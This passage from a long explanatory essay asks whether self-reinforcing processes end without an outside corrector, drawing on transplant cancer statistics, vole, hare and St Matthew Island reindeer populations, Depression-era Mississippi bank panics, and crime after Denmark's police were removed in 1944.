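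Much larger studies compare cancer rates in transplant patients with those in the general population. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2017), in *Cancer risks in recipients of renal transplants*, combined 11 studies covering 79,988 kidney recipients. For each cancer, they divided the number of cases by the number expected at the general population's rates.

| Cancer | Times the normal rate | 95% confidence interval | Share of recipients' cases above the normal rate |
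|---|---|---|---|
| Lip | 29.45 | 17.85–48.59 | 97% |
| Skin, other than melanoma | 12.14 | 6.37–23.13 | 92% |
| Kidney | 10.77 | 6.40–18.12 | 91% |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 10.66 | 8.54–13.31 | 91% |
| All cancers | 2.89 | 2.13–3.91 | 65% |
| Liver | 2.45 | 1.63–3.66 | 59% |
| Colon | 1.85 | 1.53–2.23 | 46% |
| Lung | 1.68 | 1.29–2.19 | 40% |
| Breast | 1.11 | 1.00–1.24 | 10% |
| Prostate | 1.11 | 0.95–1.31 | 10% |

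The last column is one minus the inverse of the ratio. For lymphoma, 1 − 1/10.66 is 0.91, so about nine in ten cases among recipients were in excess of the normal rate. If weakened immunity caused the whole excess, a healthy immune system would have prevented those cases. The effect of immunity could be larger, because the drugs suppress only part of the immune system, or smaller, because the excess has several other possible explanations.

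Viruses are the most important of these. The Epstein–Barr virus causes many of the lymphomas, and hepatitis viruses cause many liver cancers. A healthy immune system may prevent such cancers by controlling the virus, without attacking a tumour cell. That is still external correction, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a tumour once it existed. But viruses cannot explain the whole pattern. Cohen-Bucay, Gordon and Francis (2019), in *Non-immunological complications following kidney transplantation*, point out that dozens of cancers with no link to infection are also more common in transplant recipients.

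The drugs may also cause cancer directly. Azathioprine, an older anti-rejection drug, makes skin more sensitive to ultraviolet light, and the two highest ratios in the table are for cancers that sunlight helps to cause. Those ratios are therefore not the best evidence of immune control. People with HIV have weak immunity that is not caused by anti-rejection drugs, and they too have high rates of lymphoma and other virus-related cancers. Calì and colleagues report that the fewer CD4 T cells they have, the higher their risk, even for cancers unrelated to viruses.

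Another reason kidney cancer is a poor guide is that failing kidneys are prone to cancer even before a transplant. The ratio also varied from about 7 in Western studies to 35 in Asian ones, and it is hard to see why immune suppression would differ that much.

Closer screening is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in lymphoma. Doctors examine transplant patients often and may find cancers that would go unnoticed in other people, but breast and prostate cancers are among those that screening finds most readily, and their rates barely rose. Screening before a transplant may even hide a small rise in these two cancers, because doctors treat the ones they find. The studies followed patients for only five to ten years on average, which might be too short for some slow-growing tumours to appear.

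### How the balance differs between cancers

The brake and the immune system often do different jobs on the same cells, so no single percentage can show how much each contributes. Their relative importance does vary from one growth to another, and common moles are probably the clearest case of the brake working alone. Moles consist largely of senescent pigment cells, and *New insights and clinical advancements in cellular oncology* notes that they can remain in human skin for decades. The immune system does not remove them, yet most never become melanomas.

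Taken at face value, the transplant figures suggest that the parts of the immune system suppressed by the drugs prevent at most about one in ten cases of breast or prostate cancer. That does not prove that an internal brake prevents the rest, but there is direct evidence of one in the prostate. *Therapeutic targeting of replicative immortality* reports that in mice, loss of a protective gene called PTEN triggers senescence in the prostate through p53.

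Lung tumours show both self-limitation and external correction, along with a corrector that interferes with control. *Therapeutic targeting of replicative immortality* describes mice with a mutant RAS gene, which developed many benign lung growths with signs of senescence. The few growths that became malignant lacked those signs, which suggests they had escaped senescence.

In *Natural killer cells limit the clearance of senescent lung adenocarcinoma cells*, Stokes, Cortez-Retamozo and colleagues (2019) restored p53 in lung cancer cells. In a dish, the cells stopped dividing but few died. In the lungs of nude mice, the light signal that tracked the tumours fell to about a quarter of its starting level within ten days, and tumours also shrank in mice with no T or B cells. Removing natural killer cells, which Stokes and colleagues had expected to be responsible, made the tumours shrink faster.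 More neutrophils, monocytes and macrophages then entered the lungs, and these probably cleared the tumour cells. If so, natural killer cells had been holding back other parts of the immune system. Transplant drugs do not affect all immune cells equally, so the human transplant figure for lung cancer, 1.68 times normal, may understate or overstate immune control.

In the liver, senescence (the brake on cell division) and the immune system both matter a great deal, at least in mice. There are signs that the same is true in people. *Senescence and cell death in chronic liver injury* reports that senescent liver cells build up in patients who have both hepatitis C and HIV, and in some liver-transplant patients on immunosuppressive drugs. These patients also have damaged livers, which produce more senescent cells, so poor immune clearance may be only part of the cause.

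The internal brake becomes less reliable as a tumour develops. In *p53 Restoration in Induction and Maintenance of Senescence*, Harajly, Zalzali and colleagues (2016) restored p53 in mice with growths of the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain. Early growths became senescent, but invasive tumours did not unless the researchers added a drug or DNA-damaging treatment. So a result from early growths may not hold for advanced cancers, even in the same organ.

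Unlike moles, non-Hodgkin lymphoma seems to be stopped mainly by the immune system. Its rate rises about tenfold when drugs suppress immunity, and it is also common in people with HIV, so the immune system probably prevents most potential cases in the general population. Much of this protection comes from controlling the Epstein–Barr virus, and if that protection is lost, the cells' own limits on growth can't be relied on to replace it.

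## Do animal population booms end without predators?

In much of northern Europe, voles (small, mostly plant-eating rodents) multiply and then crash every three to five years. Their peak numbers are usually 50 to 300 times their lowest. Ecologists have argued for decades about whether these booms would end without predators. When experiments in Finland kept predators out, the booms still ended, but the voles reached a far higher density and stopped increasing because they had eaten their winter food.

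### Chitty's internal brake

In 1960 the ecologist Dennis Chitty proposed that voles regulate their own numbers. He argued that the quality of the animals deteriorates as they become crowded, until the population stops growing even without enemies, bad weather or a food shortage. He suspected that crowding changed the population's genes. Adult voles are 20–30% heavier at the peak of a population cycle than in the low years, according to Andreassen, Sundell and colleagues (2021), in *Population cycles and outbreaks of small rodents*, and the small voles of the low years mature late. But these changes may not cause the crash, since poor food could also leave voles small.

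If crowding limited growth immediately, a population would level off smoothly at its maximum. Northern voles instead keep declining through the summer, when they should be breeding fastest. A later version of Chitty's idea explains this delay by proposing that mothers at the population peak are in poor condition, perhaps because more of them are old, and pass the disadvantage on for several generations. Numbers would then keep falling long after the crowding had ended. Levay, Nasser and colleagues (2024), in *Lemming and Vole Cycles*, propose a similar mechanism, in which changes in how genes are switched on and off accumulate over generations. They think food and predators modify the cycle but do not cause it.

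### Removing predators in Finland

*Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles* (Korpimäki, Banks and Klemola, 2025) reviews 40 years of research in western Finland, where voles peak about every three years. Among voles tracked with radio collars in summer, least weasels and stoats caused 77% of deaths and birds of prey another 22%. Predators killed between 0.5% and 2% of voles a day while vole numbers were rising, and about 9% a day during the decline. The higher rate would remove 86% of a population in three weeks if no young replaced the dead. To make up the loss, each surviving female would have needed to produce 11 young every three weeks, a rate nobody has ever observed.

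Predators can kill nearly every animal in a population without controlling its size, if those animals would have starved anyway. The Finnish researchers therefore began removing predators. Between 1989 and 1992 they removed the nest sites of kestrels and Tengmalm's owls in five areas of about 3 km² each. Grass-eating voles increased only briefly, and bank voles, which live mainly in forest, unexpectedly became scarcer. The researchers suspected that weasels were killing more bank voles because there were fewer birds of prey to eat the weasels.

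In 1992, a crash year, the researchers trapped weasels and released them more than 30 km away. The voles kept declining through the summer, as they did in untouched areas. In the next crash, in 1995, the researchers removed both weasels and stoats and also reduced the number of breeding birds of prey, and the voles did not decline that summer.

The results up to 1992 were not enough to conclude that predators don't matter, because weasels made up less than 40% of the vole-eating predators, and the rest could eat the voles that the weasels would have taken. Korpimäki and colleagues warn that removing a single predator species can end up testing competition among predators.

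The two tests took place in different years and each had only three treated areas, so differences between the two crashes could explain part of the contrast. A third experiment makes this less likely. From 1997 to 1999, the researchers reduced all the main predators in four areas. Compared with untouched areas, autumn numbers of grass-eating voles rose fourfold in the low year and twofold in the peak year, and the decline began later.

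None of these experiments could show how far voles would multiply with no predators at all. Birds still flew in, and the researchers could not trap weasels in winter because the cold would have killed them in the traps. A separate experiment came closer. In spring 1996 the researchers built four one-hectare enclosures, with wire mesh that reached half a metre underground and a net overhead. By late summer 1997 voles were more than 20 times as numerous inside as outside. Over the following winter the enclosed population crashed almost to zero. The voles had clipped about 90% of the green shoots inside, compared with less than 10% outside, and had killed willows.

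Females inside the fences kept breeding through the summer and autumn despite the crowding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voles limit their own numbers. A further experiment, from 1999 to 2001, tested whether hunger had caused the crash. Extra winter food prevented a crash inside the fences but made no obvious difference outside, where predators had free access. The fences also stopped voles from leaving, which may account for some of the 20-fold difference. A boom without predators might therefore be smaller than the one inside the fences, but hunger is still the best explanation for the crash.

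The researchers also tested the idea that mothers in poor condition pass on a lasting disadvantage that keeps numbers low after a crash. In May 1998, when voles were scarce across the region, they caught some and put them into predator-free enclosures that earlier voles had grazed heavily. If these animals had inherited such a disadvantage, they should have bred poorly there. They bred well and reached higher densities than similar voles on ungrazed land outside. A small inherited disadvantage could have gone unnoticed, but it can't have kept the population low.

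Korpimäki and colleagues conclude that a shortage of good winter food first stops the voles from increasing, and that weasels and other predators then drive them down and keep them scarce. Weasel numbers lag behind vole numbers by 9 to 12 months, so the weasels are still catching up when the voles stop increasing. On this account, external correction causes most of the crash, but only after exhaustion has ended the growth. In the group's population models, weaker predation replaces the three-year cycle with ordinary yearly ups and downs.

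### A challenge from an English forest

The strongest recent evidence against this account comes from Kielder Forest in northern England. In *Density-dependent recruitment but not survival drives cyclic dynamics*, Lambin, Begon and colleagues (2025) followed 10,163 marked voles over ten years, so they could estimate births and deaths separately. Survival in spring was only 18% lower in the declining phase than in the increasing phase, while the number of new voles per existing vole fell by more than half, from 0.59 to 0.26 a month. If predators drove the cycle, survival should have varied more than the rate of new voles.

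In Kielder, every additional 100 voles per hectare in one spring delayed the start of breeding the next spring by more than 24 days, which shortened the season in which the population could grow. Lambin and colleagues suspect that heavy grazing lowers the quality of the grass in the following winter and spring. If they are right, the population limits itself through a delayed form of exhaustion. But the Finnish researchers found that voles grew and bred normally the summer after heavy grazing.

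Both groups could be right about their own voles. Kielder's population varies about 20-fold and rarely becomes very sparse, whereas grass-eating voles at the Finnish site vary 100-fold or more. Korpimäki and colleagues warn against treating mild and extreme cycles as the same. Lambin and colleagues reply that nobody has collected comparable monthly records from the northern populations, so changes in breeding could matter there too. The Finnish experiments can't rule this out, because removing predators can stop a decline even when a drop in births started it. But they do show that predators were necessary for the Finnish summer crash, and the Kielder study has no comparable removal test.

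### Fences and food in the Yukon

Snowshoe hare populations in the forests of Canada and Alaska rise and fall over about ten years. Lynx, coyotes, owls and hawks eat the hares. *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle* (Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin, 2018) describes experiments near Kluane Lake in the Yukon that changed the hares' food and predators, separately and together.

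Feeding alone did not prevent a crash. In the early 1980s, researchers felled spruce and aspen trees so that hares could eat the twigs, but the fed hares declined at the same time as unfed hares nearby. For the next cycle, they put an electric fence around one square kilometre of forest to exclude mammalian predators, scattered rabbit food in other areas, and gave one more area both a fence and food. During the peak and decline, the fence doubled the density of hares, food tripled it, and the two together raised it 11-fold. Multiplying the separate effects would have given a sixfold increase. Krebs, Boutin and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle*, called this a "more than additive effect".

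A likely explanation is that each treatment alone left the other limit in place. Extra food doesn't stop lynx from killing hares, and protection from lynx lets the hares increase until food becomes scarcer. But Krebs and colleagues found no sign that hares in untreated areas were short of winter food, so they regard the combined result as a puzzle. Predators caused 83% of deaths among radio-collared hares between 1989 and 1993, and starvation caused 9%, according to UBC News' *Arctic stakeout yields hare-raising results*.

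The 11-fold figure comes from a single fenced and fed area. The fences were too large and needed too much upkeep for the team to repeat the treatment, so an unnoticed advantage of that site might have contributed. Much of the increase in the fed areas came from hares moving in rather than from better breeding. Other errors would have made predators look less important than they were, because birds of prey could fly over the fence and hares could leave the enclosure and get eaten outside. The experiment therefore removed only some of the predation, and it can't show how dense the hares would become with no predators.

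Fewer hares are born as a crash approaches, and Krebs and colleagues attribute this to predators. Females had the highest levels of stress hormones in summers with the most predators, stressed females had fewer young, and their young were stressed too. Nobody has yet shown that those young breed less. If they do, their mothers' poor condition could prolong a decline, much as the later version of Chitty's hypothesis says, but predators would have started it. A researcher who saw only the fall in births would mistake a delayed effect of predators, an external check, for self-limitation.

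### Could an internal clock set the cycle?

Ginzburg and Krebs (2015), in *Mammalian cycles*, attribute the length of a population cycle to an internal cause, maternal condition passed from one generation to the next, and its height to an external one, predators. They compare the population to a guitar string, which plays the same note however hard it is plucked.

Their main evidence is that hare numbers follow a cycle of about ten years whether the hares' chief predators are lynx, foxes or great horned owls. They also note that lynx peak only about one year after hares. In a simple model in which predators alone cause the decline, the lag should exceed a quarter of the cycle, or about two and a half years. In some species, animals caught during a decline and moved to a laboratory still show signs of it with no predators around.

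Similar cycles with different predators are weaker evidence than they seem, because foxes could replace lynx just as owls and stoats replaced weasels in Finland. Ginzburg and Krebs also say that lemmings keep a similar cycle without predators, but they cite a study from Wrangel Island in the Russian Arctic, which has Arctic foxes and snowy owls, though no weasels or stoats. On Svalbard, where voles live without predators, Korpimäki and colleagues report that vole numbers swing widely but not in a regular cycle. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed internal clock, although bad weather might be hiding one.

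The paper made a forecast that could test its claim about the height of hare peaks. Because lynx were unusually common when hare numbers were low, it predicted a peak of only about one hare per hectare at Kluane in 2015 or 2016. *Does coat colour influence survival?* (Oli, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) reports that hares peaked there in 2016–17, but any theory of a ten-year cycle would have given roughly that timing. A low peak would not have been decisive either, because peaks at Kluane had been getting lower since the early 1980s and a forecaster could have predicted another low one without counting lynx.

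### Released from natural enemies

People who carry a species to a new continent often leave its natural enemies behind, so introductions can show how a population grows without them. European settlers brought prickly pear, an American cactus, to Australia without the insects that eat it. By 1925 it covered about 24 million hectares, about the size of the United Kingdom, and roughly half of that land was too overgrown to farm.

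In 1926 Australian scientists began releasing an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat the cactus from the inside. By 1933 the caterpillars had destroyed most of the dense stands. The climate and soil had hardly changed, so the absence of insects, rather than a favourable climate, must have been the main reason the cactus had become so dense. The cactus would have run out of suitable land eventually, but it had already taken over an area the size of a country without reaching that limit.

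Wolves had a similar effect on an island in Alaska. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* describes a dense deer population that had no large predators until people released two pairs of wolves in 1960. Within four years there were 13 wolves and far fewer deer. By 1968 only one wolf was left, and deer survived in a few areas of rough ground and thick cover. Wolves could evidently reduce the deer population to well below its earlier level. We can't rule out other causes from one island without a comparison, but the timing of the decline fits predation.

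### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The best-known boom without predators happened on St Matthew Island, 332 km² of tundra in the Bering Sea. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer there as emergency food for the crew of a navigation station. It later withdrew the crew, who had not shot any of the reindeer. The island's only other land mammals were voles and Arctic foxes.

| Summer | Reindeer | Average growth per year since the previous figure |
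|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 34% |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 28% |
| 1966 | 42 | |

Graphs of this boom usually draw a smooth curve through only these four figures. The biologist David Klein and an assistant counted 1,226 animals in 1957, and Klein added about 10% for those they had missed. The figure for 1963 comes from an aerial survey. Nobody counted the animals between 1963 and 1966, so researchers have inferred the date of the crash from skeletons. Many females had died pregnant, which points to late winter, and the evidence suggests that nearly all the deaths occurred in the winter of 1963–64.

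Klein (1968), in *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, blamed the crash on the food supply in combination with the climate. The reindeer had stripped most of the lichen, an important winter food, and had lost much of the extra weight they carried in 1957. Many later writers shortened this to a story of overpopulation, in which a herd without predators runs out of food and starves.

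*St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (Miller, Barry and Calvert, 2005) re-examines the counts and argues that the weather caused the crash. A herd running out of food should raise fewer calves, and Klein had reported a fall from 75 calves per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 later. The paper traces the 75 to a small sample that Klein himself had considered biased. The better estimate for 1957 was also 60, so the calving rate had apparently not fallen. The paper also points to the Peary caribou, which lost up to 83% of their number in a single winter of heavy snow and ice, at densities hundreds of times lower than the reindeer's.

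Klein later worked with two climate scientists to reconstruct the winter. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that it was one of the most extreme on record in the northern Bering Sea. The nearest weather station, on St Paul Island, measured record snowfall. On St Matthew, hard crusts over deep snow probably kept the reindeer from reaching the remaining food.

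Weather best explains why the herd collapsed in one winter. It is less certain that a small herd on an ungrazed island would have suffered as badly. Miller and colleagues say that it would, but none of the low-density crashes they cite killed 99% of the animals in a single year, so the loss of lichen may have made this one worse. If they are right, St Matthew is a poor example of a herd exhausting its food, because a storm that would have come anyway ended the boom before hunger could. They still expected food to limit the herd eventually. On St Paul Island, where people had also introduced reindeer, the herd peaked in 1938 and then almost died out over 12 years, though harsh winters probably contributed to the final losses.

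### Having a limit and having a safe one

All of these populations had some limit of their own, if only the amount of food or land available. In Finland, that limit was more than 20 times the density at which voles peaked when predators were present. This resembles the process in the earlier model, whose own ceiling was far above the level where its corrector held it. Voles can't multiply forever, but without the local weasels and owls they could still multiply enough to destroy a farmer's crop.

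A limit set by food can also do damage, because the animals have to use up most of their food before hunger stops them. The fenced voles killed willows, although the grasses recovered quickly. Lichen grows far more slowly. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, compared St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. In 1985, two decades after the crash, plant communities on St Matthew had only 6% as much lichen as similar ones on Hall Island, and by 2005 they had 12%. A warmer and drier climate slowed the recovery, so grazing does not explain all of the difference.

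The reindeer never recovered. According to USGS's *The Rise and Fall of St. Matthew Reindeer*, the 42 survivors included only one male, which had abnormal antlers and probably could not breed, and the last female died in 1981.

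## Do bank panics and crime waves end without central banks and police?

A bank run stops at the latest when the bank runs out of cash. Before the United States had a central bank, its bank panics ended mostly because banks refused to pay out. In 1930, one regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent freely during a panic while a neighbouring one held back. The panic ended in both regions, but far more banks closed where the Federal Reserve held back. The evidence on crime is more mixed. When the German occupiers removed the Danish police in 1944, robbery and theft multiplied, but fraud hardly changed.

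### A bubble and the panic that follows

A financial crisis often combines two processes that end in different ways. In a bubble, people buy shares, houses or farmland because they expect prices to rise, and their buying pushes prices up. A bubble can end without anyone intervening, because once too few new buyers arrive, prices stop rising, people lose their reason to buy, and owners hurry to sell. In automated trading the fall may take only minutes.

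The losses then reach the banks that lent to the buyers. Depositors who hear of the losses may rush to withdraw their money, starting a panic. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews evidence that rapid growth in lending strongly predicts banking crises.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million. It has $20 million in cash and has lent out $80 million, so it owns $10 million more than it owes. A rumour spreads, and depositors withdraw the $20 million. The bank can't call in its loans at once, so it closes, and an official called a receiver takes over to collect and sell its assets. If closure reduces the value of the loans by 20%, they bring in $64 million, but the remaining depositors are owed $70 million. People who waited lose about nine cents in the dollar. Any depositor who expects a run therefore has a reason to join it, even if the bank was sound before the run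 began.

A *lender of last resort* is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to banks in a panic when others won't. In this example, it could lend the bank $70 million, taking the bank's loans as security. The bank would pay every depositor who asked, wait for its borrowers to repay the $80 million, and then repay the central bank. If depositors trust that this will happen, most of them have no reason to withdraw.

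In their review, Correia, Luck and Verner set out which banks such lending can save. Let D be deposits, C cash and L loans. Let θ be the amount each dollar of loans will eventually bring in, and ρ the share of that value lost if the bank closes.

- The bank is insolvent, run or no run, if θ < (D − C)/L.
- A run can destroy a solvent bank if θ is at least (D − C)/L but below (D − C)/[(1 − ρ)L].

For the bank above, these limits are 0.875 and 1.09. (Loans earn interest, so θ can be greater than one.) Between the limits, an emergency loan can save the bank. Below 0.875, a loan only delays the failure, because the money to repay depositors doesn't exist.

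### Mississippi's two central banks

The Federal Reserve's organisers divided Mississippi between two districts. The southern half belonged to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which had rushed cash to banks in four earlier panics. The northern half belonged to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose directors believed that credit should shrink in a recession. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) uses this border as a natural experiment, since both halves had the same state banking law, the same examiners and much the same cotton economy.

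In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, which controlled the largest financial group in the South, collapsed in Tennessee. Over the next three weeks the Atlanta Fed increased its total credit to member banks by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis Fed reduced its own by more than $11.8 million. Mississippi's banks had no ties to Caldwell, and their depositors stayed calm for six weeks. On 19 December state officials closed three of the banks, and within a week runs had spread across the state.

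| | Atlanta half | St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|
| Banks suspending, July 1929 to June 1930 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Banks suspending, July 1930 to June 1931 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| Banks suspending, July 1931 to June 1932 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| Banks closing for good, July 1930 to June 1931 | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| Fall in number of wholesale firms, 1929 to 1933 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Fall in wholesale sales, 1929 to 1933 | 57.7% | 65.9% |

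A bank that suspends closes to depositors for at least a day and may reopen. Banks in the Atlanta half suspended more often in the year before the panic, so they don't seem to have been the stronger group. After the St. Louis Fed dropped its opposition to emergency lending in July 1931, the two halves had similar suspension rates. The gap during the panic also appeared among banks close to the border, where local conditions differed least.

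Deposits and bank lending also fell less in the Atlanta half. The whole Atlanta district, which covered several states, began to recover in the first quarter of 1931, while the slump was deepening in every other district. This recovery is weaker evidence than the Mississippi comparison, because a region that large could have recovered early for many reasons.

The panic also ended in the northern half, without generous lending. Withdrawals across Mississippi eased in February 1931, five months before the St. Louis Fed changed its policy. By then many banks had shut, and others were demanding 30 days' notice before paying out savings. Deposits in the state were 55% lower than a year earlier. As with the Finnish voles, the process stopped without the corrector, but it did much more damage first.

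Northern Mississippi might have had other problems that winter, so Jalil (2012), in *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression*, compared counties within 50 miles of the Atlanta district's border in 11 regions between the Carolinas and Texas. Raw suspension rates were lower on the Atlanta side in nine regions in 1929, but in only six in 1930 and six in 1931. Three of the five exceptions in 1930 were in Tennessee, where Caldwell's collapse hit the Atlanta side directly.

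After allowing for differences between regions, Jalil estimated that the Atlanta side's suspension rate was 11.8 percentage points lower by the end of 1930. In some regions, intervention reduced suspensions by 32 to 48%. The contrast was clearest in 1929, before the Caldwell panic, so either Atlanta's readiness to lend was already helping or the banks on its side were healthier to begin with. In 1932 and 1933 there was no clear pattern. The border study supports the Mississippi result but suggests the effect was less uniform than that state's figures imply.

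### The panic that Florida forgot

The Atlanta Fed had also faced a panic the year before. In April 1929 fruit flies infested Florida's orchards, and the federal government quarantined the state's fruit and destroyed infested groves. Depositors in and around Tampa panicked in July, and the Atlanta Fed rushed currency to member banks facing runs. Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson (2011), in *Arresting Banking Panics*, conclude that the Fed's response stopped the panic, and estimate that twice as many banks would have failed without that response.

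If that estimate is right, the lending prevented half of the potential failures. The panic's obscurity is an example of the preparedness paradox, and it biases the historical record. The famous panics are mostly ones where correction came late or failed, so someone who judged only by them might conclude that central banks can do little about bank panics.

### Were the failed banks already insolvent?

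Many economists doubt that runs destroyed many sound banks. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) studied most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and found that simple figures from published accounts could predict failures well. Failing banks had mounting losses and relied increasingly on expensive borrowing, whether or not they suffered runs.

Their review also uses data on what receivers recovered from failed banks. Among national banks (those with a federal charter) that failed between 1865 and 1934, assets covered on average only 75% of debts, and 72% at banks that had lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before failing. The share of failures that involved a run on a solvent bank is only 8% if closing a bank destroys none of its value, and 22% if closure destroys 20% of it. Official examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than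 2,000 failures, although their records cover the Depression poorly.

On this view, a run is usually a symptom of a bank's weakness rather than the cause of its failure. The Mississippi evidence suggests that the panic of 1930 was different. Examiners rated the assets as good at 37 of the 67 banks in the St. Louis half that suspended during the panic, but at only three of the 12 in the Atlanta half. By lending, the Atlanta Fed apparently kept sound banks open and let many weak ones close, as a lender of last resort is meant to do.

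Richardson and Troost also applied a statistical model that earlier researchers had used to argue that weak banks caused the failures. Weakness predicted which banks got into trouble, but during the 1930 panic, banks on the Atlanta side were still at lower risk than similar banks on the other side. These findings are compatible, since the banks with the largest losses may fail first and the severity of the panic may determine how many fail.

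Panic can also cause low recoveries. Examiners estimated the value of the assets that 39 Mississippi banks had left after the first sales. By the end of 1933, receivers in the Atlanta half had recovered 99% of the estimate, compared with 80% in the St. Louis half, where they had far more to sell. A bank might therefore look insolvent afterwards partly because its neighbours had failed too. But Correia and colleagues point out that receivers of national banks usually held assets for years to avoid selling them cheaply.

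The insolvency view is probably right about most bank failures in American history, but it doesn't show that emergency lending is useless. The review accepts the Mississippi study as evidence that lending reduced panics, and it reports more failures at the height of the Depression than banks' earlier financial accounts can explain. A run can also do harm without closing a bank. *Bank Lending and Deposit Crunches during the Great Depression*, by Mitchener and Richardson, found that surviving banks cut their lending when depositors withdrew in panics. These cuts accounted for about a third of the fall in bank lending between 1929 and 1932, more than twice as much as bank failures did.

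But a lender of last resort can't undo the losses left by a bubble. Correia and colleagues cite a study of many countries which found that banking crises led to severe falls in credit and output even without panics.

### How panics ended before the Federal Reserve

Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, a bank facing a severe run could suspend withdrawals. Suspension had no clear basis in law, but examiners tolerated and sometimes encouraged it. It gave examiners time to inspect the bank's loans and let the bank reopen if it was solvent. A bank can suspend withdrawals wherever it is, so suspension resembles self-limitation.

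Suspending withdrawals protected individual banks but worked badly for the system as a whole. Small-town banks kept much of their reserves with banks in larger cities, above all New York. *Did the Founding of the Federal Reserve Affect the Vulnerability of the Interbank System?* (Carlson and Wheelock, 2018) describes how banks across the country tried to withdraw these reserves at the same time in a panic. Between May and October 1893, country banks withdrew sums equal to 2.5% of their total assets from banks elsewhere, whereas in normal years they added 0.6% over the same months. When the New York banks suspended, the shortage passed to banks that depended on them, which had to suspend as well. Suspension also left firms struggling to make payments over long distances.

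Banks also organised help through *clearing houses*, associations that settled payments between their members. In a panic, a clearing house could issue certificates that its members jointly guaranteed, and a bank could use them instead of scarce cash to pay other members. In 1893 and 1907, some clearing houses issued small certificates directly to the public. Solvent banks could also borrow from other banks or raise money from their owners.

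Panics before 1914 therefore ended without a central bank, but with help from other external correctors. A clearing house acted as a private lender of last resort. Its weakness was that its members had to agree to bear the risk of helping their rivals. The New York clearing house performed well in the panic of 1873 but less well in later ones, according to the review by Correia and colleagues.

### When a rescuer makes people less careful

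The arrival of the Federal Reserve led national banks to keep less of their assets in liquid form, such as cash and deposits at other banks. Carlson and Wheelock compared the two decades before it opened with the 1920s. Liquid assets fell from 26.3% to 12.0% of total assets at banks in New York, Chicago and St. Louis, and from 20.7% to 13.6% at banks in small towns.

Part of the reduction was deliberate, because Congress had lowered the reserves that banks were required to hold. But many banks also cut the reserves they held above the requirement. Banks seem to have held less where borrowing from the Federal Reserve was cheaper. In 1924 and 1925, small-town banks held liquid assets of 12.7% on average in the districts where it was cheapest, and 16.3% elsewhere.

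Carlson and Wheelock then calculated how a panic as severe as the one in 1893 would have affected banks at different dates. Before 1914, withdrawals from small-town banks would have used up 72.5% of their liquid assets on average. In the 1920s the figure would have been 136.3%, more than the banks had. The system had become safer in another respect, because banks held fewer deposits with one another and one bank's losses were less likely to bring down the next. Holding less cash also let banks lend more. That may have been worth the risk as long as the Federal Reserve lent in an emergency, but much of it did not do so in 1930.

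Deposit insurance can have a similar effect. Correia and colleagues describe research on American states that insured some bank deposits before the federal government did. Insured banks expanded during the farm boom of the First World War and reduced their cash and capital, then suffered heavy losses when crop prices fell.

Removal tests may overstate how bad things would have been if the corrector had never existed, because its absence does more damage once people have come to rely on it. In 1930, the northern half of Mississippi had a central bank that held back, which is different from never having had one. The comparison between the two halves is still fair, because banks in both held an average of 38% of their assets in liquid form in 1929. But banks in both halves might have been more cautious in a country with no Federal Reserve.

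### Crime without police

On 19 September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark dissolved the Danish police and deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps. Until liberation the following May, unarmed watchmen did most of the remaining policing. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, Copenhagen had about ten reported robberies in all of 1939 and about ten a month by 1943. After the arrests the figure soon reached about 100 a month. Theft claims to insurance companies rose about tenfold.

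Fraud and embezzlement did not rise noticeably. Andenaes thought this was because the culprit is usually easy to identify once someone discovers the crime. An embezzling clerk has to fear his employer even without police on the streets, whereas a masked robber mainly has to fear being caught.

Robbery had already multiplied during the war while the police were still at work, and the last months of the occupation brought more weapons and disorder, so some of the later increase would probably have happened even with police. But the jump came soon after the arrests, and the crimes that rose were those in which police matter most. The police were absent for less than eight months, which is too short to show where robbery would have levelled off.

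Police strikes have produced less consistent results. When Montreal's police walked out for a day in October 1969, robbers raided banks and crowds looted shops, although some of the worst violence came from an existing dispute between taxi drivers and a limousine company. The sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl later examined strikes in 11 American cities during the 1970s and found no consistent effect on reported crime. Supervisors and other forces often cover for strikers, so a strike may remove only part of the external correction. Victims may also see little point in reporting a theft to a police force on strike, which would hide an increase in crime.

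Changes in police numbers give better evidence about ordinary policing. After the London bombings of July 2005, the police increased deployment in central London by about a third for six weeks. The economists Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt found that crime there fell by roughly 13% compared with outer London, and rose again when the extra officers left. Street theft and violence fell, but burglary did not. In Buenos Aires, guards posted outside Jewish institutions after a bombing in 1994 reduced car theft on the same block by about 75% but had little effect a block or two away. Critics of that study argued that some of the thieves had moved to other streets.

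Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated that a 10% increase in police in American cities reduces murders by about 7% but property crimes by less than 2%. What officers do also matters. When New York police cut back on stops and fines for minor offences in the winter of 2014–15, reports of major crime fell slightly. Officers were still answering emergency calls, so this tested one police tactic, not the absence of police. None of these studies can show how far crime would rise with no police at all. The Danish case remains the most informative evidence on that question.

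### Two models of riots

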